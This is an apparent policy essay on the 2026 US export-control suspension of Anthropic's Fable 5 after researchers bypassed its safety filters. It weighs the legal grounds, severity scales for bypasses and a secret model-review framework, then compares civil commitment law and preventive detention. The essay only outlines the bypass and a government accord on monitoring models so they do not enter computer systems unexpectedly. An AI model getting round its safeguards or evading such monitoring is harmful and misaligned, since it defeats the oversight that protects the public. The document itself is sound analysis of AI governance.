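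The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved American organizations. Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government early access to future models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security.

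### The legal grounds and why they were new

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

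Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the department notify a company by letter that it needs a license for a particular item, if the department finds an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

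Unlike a chip shipped abroad, Fable 5 stays on its server when a user in Toronto sends it a question, and only the answer crosses the border. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, cites a 2016 rule in which the department explained that merely potential access to a technology does not "release" it, because such access does not reveal how the technology works. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), adds that the department had issued three advisory opinions treating remote use of cloud software as outside export law. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under that law, which suggests that its members thought the law did not already cover it.

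The government could reply that access sometimes does transfer the technology. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes recover the source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

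Rozenshtein thinks the government had a more plausible theory, that Anthropic exports the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. This theory supports a ban on dangerous answers. It supports a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which is a factual question.

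Mayer Brown also found no precedent for the order's reach. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries. The firm did think the models' reported hacking ability gave the government some factual basis for fearing that the models might be diverted to foreign intelligence services. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

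Some export lawyers were more sympathetic. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case that export law has always covered intangible software, and that the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. That is a reasonable way to handle an emergency if somebody settles the dispute soon.

### Capability, doubted safeguards and a distrusted company

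In his letter, Lutnick gave the risk of use by foreign military intelligence as the reason. David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Both men were describing misuse. In their reported statements, none of the officials accused Fable 5 of deceiving its users or attacking anything without being asked, so the government would have had no case under the disposition rule.

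The order was not based purely on capability either. Officials knew about the release in advance, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. On June 11 officials became less confident that the safeguards would keep the underlying model's hacking ability from the public, which is a reason under the residual-risk rule. They learned nothing new about the ability itself, which Anthropic had advertised since April.

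Officials also gave an explanation closer to the capability rule. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes one as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. In another report, an official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration first. Anthropic can fix its safeguards if they are the problem, but it can only wait if the problem is that government computers are badly defended. When Lutnick eased the controls, he cited Anthropic's progress on the risks and its safeguards, which better fits the safeguards explanation.

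The administration complained about the company's disposition, not the model's. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar charge from a senior official.

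A developer's attitude does matter to the remaining risk, because safeguards need constant repair. But officials can easily use attitude as a criterion to punish a company they dislike, and the government had reason to dislike Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor.

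### Was one bypass enough?

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow. It said the bypass had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that nobody had found a universal method for unlocking a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to bypasses, so if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no company could release a new one.

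Anthropic also argued that the same ability was available elsewhere. Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw in only one case. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, and all of them could do it, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. This is a strong reply to the reason in Lutnick's letter, because Chinese military intelligence did not need an American model to get that result.

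The government could answer that the bypass was a warning, because if Amazon's researchers got past the filters within two days of the launch, someone else might soon get further. How serious the warning was depends on which requests got through. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a small failure lets through only some of those. It says the reported bypass was one of these small failures. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

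Anthropic's defence has weak points. The company's first statement mentioned the minor flaws but not the exploit code, which it disclosed on June 30. It also had an interest in finding that other models could do the same. And because Anthropic itself expects somebody to discover a universal bypass eventually, officials were right to take such reports seriously. Still, the public evidence about this bypass supports demanding a quick repair much better than it supports a worldwide shutdown.

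The two sides had no agreed way to measure a bypass's severity. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 concentrated on the first two. A government could reasonably also weigh the other two, because even a modest technique can do a lot of damage if anyone can find it online and use it on the first try.

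### Critics who would keep the power to block

Most of the prominent critics did not deny that a government should be able to stop a release. Anthropic itself said the government should have this power under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that licensing may be necessary but calls this version arbitrary, because officials acted after the release and without any agreed threshold. AI Village, which helped draft an open letter from security experts against the order, says in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states have a right to regulate their companies.

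On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asks what evidence supported the finding of risk, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. A company needs answers to questions like these to comply with a standard or challenge it in court.

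The Atlantic Council proposes public criteria, a notice period and a way to appeal. Before suspending a model already in public use, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

The deadlines would have helped in June, but requiring a finding that harm is already under way goes too far. The government could not act on capability evidence, however strong, until the first attacks had happened. Requiring a written finding of serious risk instead, with the same deadlines, would protect companies and let the government act before an attack.

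The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop telling the government about problems if their reports can lead to enforcement. The Fable 5 order gives them a reason to hesitate, because one report of a bypass led to a total shutdown within about a day. Rasser wants a statutory review agency with remedies proportionate to the problem and the same process for every developer.

Other critics objected to using export law in particular. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that users can disguise their location, and that the order did not stop an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. An order against foreign users would therefore either fail to keep the model's answers from foreigners or, as happened, become a ban on everyone.

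### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Soon afterward, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios calls this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

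OpenAI complied on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, it objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, saying that it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Nobody had reported a bypass of GPT-5.6's safeguards, so the case for restricting it rested more on capability than it had with Fable 5. But the restriction was also much milder, because it was temporary, came before customers depended on the model, and was formally a request. OpenAI had been working with the administration since before the Fable 5 order, though by late June it also knew what could happen to a company that refused.

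The review that Trump ordered on June 2 was supposed to replace such improvised decisions. The White House announced in early August that the framework was ready, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the text published.

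The arrangement was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

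Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model with dangerous hacking ability and excellent safeguards would pass. If it would, the government is applying a residual-risk rule. If every model above the classified threshold has to wait until government systems are better defended, the framework is closer to a capability rule.

The government also has little capacity to make these judgments well. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing center has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

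A separate agreement, the administration's AI accord, brought models' own behavior into federal policy. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by the end of December they would hire outside auditors and announce controls that monitor their models' alignment, so that the models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The milestones the White House announced cover monitoring and auditing, but none makes a release depend on the results.

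### What free-speech law adds

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to block a publication in advance, a step lawyers call prior restraint. A federal court nevertheless blocked one in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews, and wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons.

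The Atomic Energy Act covered anyone who disclosed restricted data with "reason to believe" that it would be used to injure the United States or benefit another nation, so the government did not have to show that Morland or the magazine wished to help a foreign power. The case therefore depended on what readers might do with the article. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but found that it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He recognized that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but he barred publication of the technical material because wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war.

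In this case, an American court restrained dangerous information without evidence of bad intent. But it is a weak precedent because no appeals court ruled on the merits. The government dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the magazine published the article in November. This outcome supports Anthropic's argument that a restraint achieves little once the same capability is available elsewhere.

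Warren also had a stronger legal basis than Lutnick. The Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed the government to ask for an injunction, and the government had to persuade a judge to grant it. Lutnick stretched an export law, and the order took effect without a hearing. However, a hosted AI model is less obviously speech than a magazine article. The Harvard essay notes that the export regulations exempt widely disseminated software, that this exemption reflects free-speech values, and that Anthropic might plausibly have invoked it. The exemption would probably fit published weights better than Fable 5, which people could use but not copy.

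A 1990s dispute over encryption suggests how a court might treat a licensing system for AI models. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required a license. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein because the rules gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. If judges applied the same reasoning to AI, the government could still block a model because of what it can do, but it would need published standards, a deadline for each decision and prompt review by a court.

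## Why does the law refuse to detain people for dangerousness alone?

Governments sometimes want to confine people who have committed no crime, or who have already served their sentence, because they fear what those people will do next. They usually do this through civil commitment, a court order that holds someone, normally in a psychiatric hospital, for treatment and public safety rather than punishment. In the United States and most of Europe, a court generally can't order commitment just because it expects violence; the state must also prove another condition, usually a mental disorder. This requirement resembles the disposition rule for AI models, but courts developed it for people, and the reasons for it concern human responsibility and forecasting errors.

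### Illness and danger

American courts first decided that mental illness alone does not justify detention. Kenneth Donaldson's father committed him to a Florida state hospital in 1957, after a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and he was held there for about 15 years. He did nothing dangerous, received little treatment and kept asking to leave, and friends offered to help him live outside. Open Oregon's *Legal Limits on Civil Commitment* recounts how he sued the hospital's staff and won a unanimous Supreme Court ruling in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975). The Court held that a state may not, "without more", confine a harmless person who can live safely in freedom, alone or with the help of family or friends. The justices also rejected public unease as a reason, because it would let a state lock up people for being unattractive or eccentric.

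The Court never defined the "more". Some advocates of wider commitment argue that a serious need for treatment could qualify, but legislatures have generally required danger to others or to oneself.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court decided how strong the proof must be to commit someone to a mental hospital. Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him after he threatened her. He had delusions, and two psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous. Addington admitted that he was ill but denied being dangerous. He wanted the state to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. Texas's highest court required only that the state's case be more likely true than not.

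The Supreme Court chose "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between the ordinary civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Pollock explains the reasoning in *Kansas v. Hendricks*, a law review note on a later case. The civil standard would put too many people at risk of wrongful confinement, which takes away their freedom and marks them as mentally ill. But psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove illness and danger beyond reasonable doubt.

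In *Addington*, the Court accepted weaker proof because the facts are hard to know and because commitment also serves the patient, so a mistaken refusal to commit does harm too. The second reason applies only if the person has an illness that a hospital can treat. Janus, in *Preventing Sexual Violence*, calls *Addington* a therapeutic compromise, in which the state may do without the safeguards of criminal law because it is offering therapy. The state loses that justification if it only wants to confine a dangerous person.

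### A dangerous man who was no longer ill

In 1984 a Louisiana court found Terry Foucha not guilty of aggravated burglary and illegally firing a gun, because he had been insane at the time, and sent him to a psychiatric hospital. Four years later a hospital panel reported that he had shown no mental illness since his admission and recommended releasing him under conditions. A doctor testified that Foucha had probably recovered from a psychosis brought on by drugs. But he also had an antisocial personality, which the doctor thought was untreatable but not a mental disease, and he had been in several fights at the hospital. The doctor would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that Foucha was safe. Louisiana law required Foucha to prove that he was not dangerous, and when he failed to do so, the judge sent him back to the hospital.

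The U.S. Supreme Court overturned this result by five votes to four in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). Louisiana could not punish Foucha, because it had acquitted him, or hold him as a psychiatric patient, because nobody claimed he was still ill. That left only his dangerousness. The majority thought that if this were enough, a state could also keep any convict with a similar personality confined after his sentence ended, and the country would be a step away from replacing criminal trials with confinement for dangerousness. If Foucha had assaulted other patients, Louisiana could prosecute him. The majority treated pretrial detention differently because it is brief and follows a criminal charge.

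The ruling is fairly narrow. The justices had no strong forecast of danger before them, because nobody had testified that Foucha would be dangerous and Louisiana did not have to prove anything. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote made the majority, wrote separately that a state might be able to hold a sane acquittee under a law that matched the length and kind of detention to the danger and took account of the crime, because a court had already found that such a person committed a criminal act. She would still not allow a state to hold someone as a mental patient without a medical justification.

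Louisiana prosecutors asked the Court to reconsider *Foucha* in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Connick, Butler and Allemand, 2023), which referred to acquittees who had "supposedly" regained their sanity.

### Laws for sexual offenders

The hardest cases for the rule have involved sexual violence. In 1987 Earl Shriner was about to leave a Washington prison after serving ten years for kidnapping and assaulting two girls. Larsen and Schopp (2019), in *Sexual Predator Laws*, recount that prison officials learned he planned to torture and kill children. They tried to have him committed, but state law required a recent dangerous act, and he had had little opportunity for one in prison. Two years after his release, Shriner raped and mutilated a seven-year-old boy.

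Washington responded with a law that let the state confine certain sexual offenders after their sentences ended. At least twenty states now have such laws. Most require a conviction or charge for a sexual offense, a mental disorder or "abnormality", and a likelihood of further sexual violence.

Kansas first used its version against Leroy Hendricks, who had abused children repeatedly since 1955. A psychiatric hospital discharged him as safe in 1965, and he soon assaulted two more children. He told the jury that he could not control the urge when under stress, and that the only sure way to stop him was "to die". The jury found unanimously, beyond reasonable doubt, that he met the law's definition of a sexually violent predator.

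In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Hendricks's commitment. They repeated that dangerousness alone is ordinarily not enough for indefinite confinement, and that the Court had approved commitment laws that coupled danger with "some additional factor". Hendricks argued that this factor had to be a mental illness, and that Kansas politicians had made up the term "mental abnormality". The majority replied that the label did not matter, but the condition had to limit commitment to people who could not control their dangerousness. They found that Hendricks's pedophilia, together with his testimony, met this requirement. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented on other grounds, but accepted that Kansas could class Hendricks as mentally ill and dangerous.

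Five years later the justices had to decide how much loss of control was necessary. Michael Crane had exposed himself to a tanning salon attendant and, half an hour later, grabbed a video store clerk by the neck and threatened to rape her. He had exhibitionism and antisocial personality disorder, but the state's experts agreed that he had some ability to control himself. The Kansas Supreme Court read *Hendricks* as requiring a complete inability to control oneself and ruled for Crane.

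In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading by seven votes to two, but also rejected the state's view that no finding about control was necessary. The state must prove "serious difficulty in controlling behavior", enough to distinguish the person from a "dangerous but typical recidivist". The majority cited an estimate that 40% to 60% of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder. If that diagnosis and a forecast of danger were enough, a state could keep a large share of its prisoners detained after their sentences ended.

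The test seems to have changed little in practice. Officials in Kansas and California told the Los Angeles Times that they could work with it (*High Court Tightens Rules for Confining Sex Offenders*). Still, according to Psychiatric News, states held only about 1,200 sex offenders under these laws in January 2002, when American prisons and jails held about two million people.

### The European rule

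The European Convention on Human Rights lists the permitted grounds for detention, and general dangerousness is not among them. One ground is that a person is "of unsound mind". The European Court of Human Rights interpreted this phrase in *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), a case about a Dutch man held in psychiatric hospitals since 1968. Dutch courts had renewed his detention several times without ever hearing him.

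The judges set three conditions. Objective medical expertise must reliably show a true mental disorder, the disorder must be serious enough to warrant compulsory confinement, and confinement may continue only as long as the disorder does. They also barred states from detaining people merely because their views or behavior depart from their society's norms. The judges accepted that Frits Winterwerp's detention met the three conditions, but found that the Netherlands had denied him a proper court review.

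The third condition would have freed Foucha too. In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court ruled against Germany for holding a dangerous offender past the ten-year limit that applied when he was sentenced. Germany then passed a law, similar to the one in *Hendricks*, that allowed such people to be detained in therapeutic institutions if they had a "mental disorder", a broader term than mental illness. In 2018 the Court accepted detention on a similar basis. Legislators in both systems responded to the limit on detention by broadening the mental-condition requirement rather than dropping it.

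### Desert, disease and the gap between them

Criminal law works partly by giving people advance notice of what will be punished, so that they can choose to avoid it. Someone who is likely to rob a bank can still decide not to. If the state detains that person now, it treats them as if they had already chosen to commit the robbery.

The legal scholar Stephen Morse argues that the state has two main justifications for taking away a person's liberty, desert and disease. People who commit crimes deserve punishment. People whose disorder prevents them from responding to reasons are not responsible, so detaining them does not override a responsible choice. People who are dangerous and responsible, but have done nothing for which they still deserve punishment, fall into a gap between these two groups. Morse thinks the state should mostly leave them free and accept the danger to the public, which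 a case like Shriner's shows is serious.

Morse's position creates a difficulty for laws like Kansas's. Hendricks had served almost ten years because a court held him responsible for his crimes, and Kansas then confined him because he could not control himself. If his disorder took away his responsibility, his prison sentence is hard to justify. If it did not, Morse would say that the state had no ground to detain him after his sentence, however dangerous he was. A defender of the law could reply that Hendricks was partly responsible, enough to be blamed but not enough to be released, but then the state can use both justifications against the same person.

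Slobogin (2011), in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing*, argues instead that the state should rely on criminal law when the threat of serious punishment can affect a person, and may use a separate system when it can't, because criminal law is then powerless to protect the public. People with psychosis may not know they are committing a crime, or may believe they are defending themselves, so the threat does not affect them. Some people with extreme problems of impulse control also qualify for the separate system. Unlike Morse's account, this one does not imply that Hendricks's prison sentence was a mistake, since a person may deserve punishment that failed to deter him.

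Slobogin also thinks his account explains more of the law. States have long detained enemy soldiers and people with contagious diseases to prevent harm. A theory based on lack of responsibility can't explain this, because these people are usually responsible adults. Slobogin counts both groups as undeterrable, because a soldier is under orders and a contagious person endangers others just by being among them.

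The weakness in Slobogin's exception is the difficulty of deciding who is undeterrable. Every repeat offender has offended at least once despite the threat of punishment. If that were proof, the exception would cover ordinary burglars, as Slobogin recognizes. He therefore would require extreme incapacity, and cites a Minnesota court that required "an utter lack of power" to control sexual impulses. Hendricks would probably meet that standard, given his own testimony, but Crane probably would not. *Crane* requires only serious difficulty in controlling behavior, so the law permits more detention than Slobogin, its best defender, can easily justify.

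Janus argues for a similar limit on different grounds. In his view, the state may use civil commitment only when it cannot convict a person because their mental condition makes them unfit for trial or not responsible. This would rule out most commitments of sexual offenders after prison, because the state has already convicted them. Janus was not neutral, having represented a man facing commitment under such a law in Minnesota, but he takes seriously the *Foucha* majority's fear of a second, easier system of imprisonment.

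Kimberly Kessler Ferzan has proposed a third ground for restraining people, besides desert and disease, that covers some people in Morse's gap. An attacker loses the right to object to the victim's use of necessary force, even if the attack has not yet done any harm. Ferzan argues that, in the same way, a responsible person who intends serious harm and starts acting on that intention becomes liable to restraint by the state. The restraint must be proportionate and no more than prevention requires, so it may be supervision or limits on movement rather than detention.

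On Ferzan's account, if Shriner had taken steps to carry out his plans, the state could have restrained him without pretending that he was ill or waiting until he attacked somebody. If he had only formed the plans, it could not. This seems a better test than a diagnosis because it depends on what the person is doing to bring about a particular harm. It also means that no statistical score could justify restraint by itself, since someone can be the kind of person who often turns violent without having taken any step toward violence.

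### Is "mental abnormality" a circular test?

Kansas defined a mental abnormality as a condition affecting a person's emotions or will that "predisposes the person to commit sexually violent offenses". Critics call this circular, because the state infers the abnormality from the person's crimes and then cites it as the reason to expect more crimes. If the crimes are the only evidence of the abnormality, it adds nothing to the forecast.

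The Kansas legislature made the complaint easier to make by finding, in the preamble to its law, that sexually violent predators generally do not have the kind of mental disease that the state's ordinary commitment law covers, and that existing treatments did not suit them. A legislature that wants to confine people who are dangerous but not ill can therefore name a new condition that describes them. John La Fond, writing about Washington's earlier law and quoted by Pollock, saw "literally no stopping point" to this logic, which states could also apply to drunk drivers, domestic abusers or users of crack cocaine.

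Hendricks's case is less circular than the definition. Psychiatrists recognize pedophilia as a disorder in its own right, and he described urges that he could not control, so the evidence went beyond his list of offenses. *Crane* made evidence about self-control part of the constitutional test. The circularity objection is stronger for antisocial personality disorder, which doctors diagnose largely from a history of breaking rules and harming people.

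The control test has problems of its own. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Crane*, asked how a judge could explain it to a jury. Must the person be 42% unable to control himself, or unable 3 times out of 10? This objection has no good answer, because nobody can observe whether a person could not resist an impulse or merely did not. Scalia also thought control was the wrong criterion, because a man with an iron will who has the delusion that every woman invites his advances is surely dangerous. He was right about this, and the majority left room for such cases by noting that courts had not usually distinguished disorders of the will from disorders of emotion or understanding.

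Larsen and Schopp conclude that states should abolish these laws. Courts would instead give responsible offenders longer sentences, through mandatory minimums and laws on repeat offenders, and send those with severe mental illness to ordinary commitment. The state would be more honest about what it is doing. But the change would not affect people already near the end of their sentences, because the Constitution forbids lengthening a punishment after the crime. It may also imprison more harmless people, since a judge who fixes a long sentence at the start has to guess how dangerous the offender will be decades later, whereas Kansas had to review each commitment every year.

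La Fond's prediction has partly come true. California's SB 43, passed in 2023, allows commitment for severe substance use disorder, including chronic alcoholism. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) describes this law and a 2025 change in New York, where a "substantial risk of harm" can now include being unable to meet one's basic needs for food, shelter or medical care. Neither state allows commitment for danger alone. They have mostly loosened the danger requirement to reach people who are ill and neglecting themselves, whereas La Fond feared lifetime detention for criminals.

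### How many harmless people would a forecast detain?

Even someone who cares only about safety has reason to want an additional condition, because serious violence is rare and predictions that someone will commit it are usually wrong. Suppose that 10 people in a group of 1,000 will commit a serious act of violence, and that a test is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and harmless people. The test flags 9 of the 10 dangerous people, but it also flags 99 of the 990 harmless people. If the state detained all 108, it would hold 11 harmless people for every dangerous one, and one dangerous person would still be free.

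In general, let *b* be the base rate, meaning the share of the group who are dangerous. Let *s* be the share of dangerous people whom the test flags, and *f* the share of harmless people whom it flags by mistake. Then

> share of flagged people who are dangerous = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With *b* = 0.01, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, this gives 0.083, or about 8%. Real tests are less accurate. Slobogin reports that a typical statistical tool can flag 80% of dangerous people while wrongly flagging 30% of harmless ones. The table compares the two tests in groups of 1,000 people.

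| Dangerous people in the group | Flagged by the 90% test | Share of these who are dangerous | Flagged by the typical tool | Share of these who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 8% | 305 | 3% |
| 100 | 180 | 50% | 350 | 23% |
| 250 | 300 | 75% | 425 | 47% |
| 500 | 500 | 90% | 550 | 73% |

The same tool is moderately informative about a group in which half the people will offend, but nearly useless for screening the public. Working out how many of a test's warnings are false therefore requires the base rate as well as the test's accuracy.

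In a 2012 BMJ review, the psychiatrist Seena Fazel and colleagues examined how well risk assessment tools predict violence and other offending. They combined 73 samples with 24,827 people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients, about 24% of whom offended during an average follow-up of about four years. Among people whom the violence tools rated as a moderate or high risk, a median of 41% went on to be violent, compared with 9% of those rated low risk. The tools gave a moderate or high rating to 92% of the people who became violent, but also to 64% of those who did not. They are thus much better at identifying people who can safely be released than people to detain. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using such tools as the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release.

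Later tools have not changed this much. In 2016 Fazel and colleagues published OxRec, a calculator based on 47,326 people who had left Swedish prisons. In a test over two years, 37% of those it rated above its cutoff committed a new violent offense, as did 11% of those below it. These figures probably understate the danger somewhat, because they include only recorded offenses, and some violent offenders are never caught.

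A state that detains everyone it considers dangerous also stops learning about its mistakes, because a harmless person in a locked ward cannot show that they would have done nothing outside. A 1966 American court ruling, *Baxstrom v. Herold*, accidentally allowed a check by forcing New York to move nearly a thousand patients from hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary ones. The state had held all of them as too dangerous for an ordinary ward, and many later went home. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza found that over about four years roughly 20% assaulted someone, and about 3% returned to a secure hospital. Many of the patients were middle-aged or older, so the result is weaker evidence about young offenders.

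### What the additional condition does to the numbers

In a city of a million adults with the first base rate, 10,000 are dangerous. If the city detained everyone the 90% test flagged, it would hold 108,000 people, 99,000 of them harmless. If it could detain only those flagged people who also had a disorder that affects one adult in 1,000 and has no connection with violence, it would hold 108 people, 99 of them harmless. The forecasts would be no more accurate, but the city would detain a thousandth as many harmless people.

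If the condition is connected with violence, the forecasts improve too. If a quarter of the 1,000 people with the disorder were dangerous, the test would flag 300, of whom only 75 would be harmless. In practice, past violence probably improves the forecasts more than the diagnosis does. Slobogin cites John Monahan, a specialist in violence prediction, who wrote that no risk factor has been studied more thoroughly than criminal history or has given more reliable results. The Kansas law requires a charge or conviction as well as an abnormality. The conviction raises the base rate, and the abnormality requirement, as interpreted in *Crane*, keeps the state from holding every convict with a bad score.

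A high standard of proof doesn't by itself prevent wrong predictions of violence. "Clear and convincing" describes how sure a court must be that a person fits the legal definition, and the definition may require only that violence is "likely". Slobogin's example is the Texas death penalty law, which requires prosecutors to prove beyond reasonable doubt that there is "a probability" of future violence. They can meet that standard even if the chance is below 50%. Similarly, a court could be certain that a man belongs to a group in which 41% turn violent, but if it predicted that he would turn violent, it would probably be wrong.

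Slobogin would instead tie the required risk to the length of detention. Police may stop a person on the street for about twenty minutes on a suspicion that judges have put at 20% to 30%. He would require something like 50% for confinement, and more the longer it lasts. By the accuracy figures he reports, a tool reaches 50% only in a group where more than a quarter of the people are dangerous, so his rule would exclude screening of the general public even without requiring mental illness.

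### Would better forecasts change the rule?

The argument from error depends on how accurate the test is. If the original test had been right 99.9% of the time, it would have flagged about 11 people in the group of 1,000, and 10 of them would have been dangerous. The state would then make proportionally fewer mistakes than some criminal justice systems do, and someone who objected only to errors would have little reason to object.

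Slobogin supports more preventive detention than most legal scholars, but even he requires a crime, or conduct that makes one imminent, however accurate the forecast is. Otherwise the state could confine people for their age, poverty or genes, which they can do little or nothing to change, and law-abiding people would have to avoid any harmless circumstance that correlates with violence. Ferzan reaches the same conclusion, because in her view a person who has not begun to act on a harmful intention has not made himself liable to anything.

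This second argument is about what the state owes to someone who can still choose. It is the stronger of the two in the long run because better forecasting doesn't weaken it, but it protects only beings who can choose and have an interest in remaining free.

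## Which coercive regimes act on danger without a bad disposition?

American and European law restricts many people, animals and substances because of the harm they might do, whether or not they have shown any harmful tendency. Health officers can quarantine a traveler who has no symptoms and intends no harm. A circus must pay for the damage its elephant does, even if the elephant is tame. A company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe.

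Such powers are fairly common even over people. Klein and Wittes (2011), in *Preventive Detention in American Theory and Practice*, list American powers to detain enemy soldiers, people awaiting trial or deportation, witnesses, carriers of disease and people who are drunk. They conclude that American law mostly allows preventive detention in principle, but only as far as necessary. Many of these laws therefore require another fact in addition to danger.

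For prisoners of war, the second fact is membership in the enemy's forces. An army that captures a soldier does not have to ask whether he wants to keep fighting. The U.S. Supreme Court has reasoned that an enemy's allegiance commits him to help his own side at every opportunity, so the law presumes a hostile disposition from the soldier's status. His captors must release him when the fighting ends.

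Other regimes use different triggers, and they don't all put the burden of proof on the government.

| Regime | Trigger | Who must prove what | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Infection or exposure | The health authority: that confinement is necessary | Ends when the risk of infection does |
| Pretrial detention (US) | A serious charge and predicted danger | The prosecutor: that no conditions of release would protect the public | Ends with the trial |
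| Wild animals (England and Wales) | Species | The victim: that the animal did the damage | The keeper pays but may keep the animal |
| Banned dogs (England and Wales) | Physical type | The owner: that the dog is not of the type | A court can spare a safe dog |
| Dangerous pathogens (US) | A place on a government list | The laboratory: that it and its staff qualify | Approved work continues |
| New drugs (US) | Being a new drug | The maker: that the drug is safe and works | Covers sale, with exceptions for trials |

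### Quarantine

The usual authority for American public-health powers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), although nobody in that case was detained. The Board of Health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had ordered all residents to be vaccinated against smallpox. Henning Jacobson refused, arguing that vaccination was useless and might make him ill. A local court fined him $5, according to Syracuse University's *Jacobson v Mass*.

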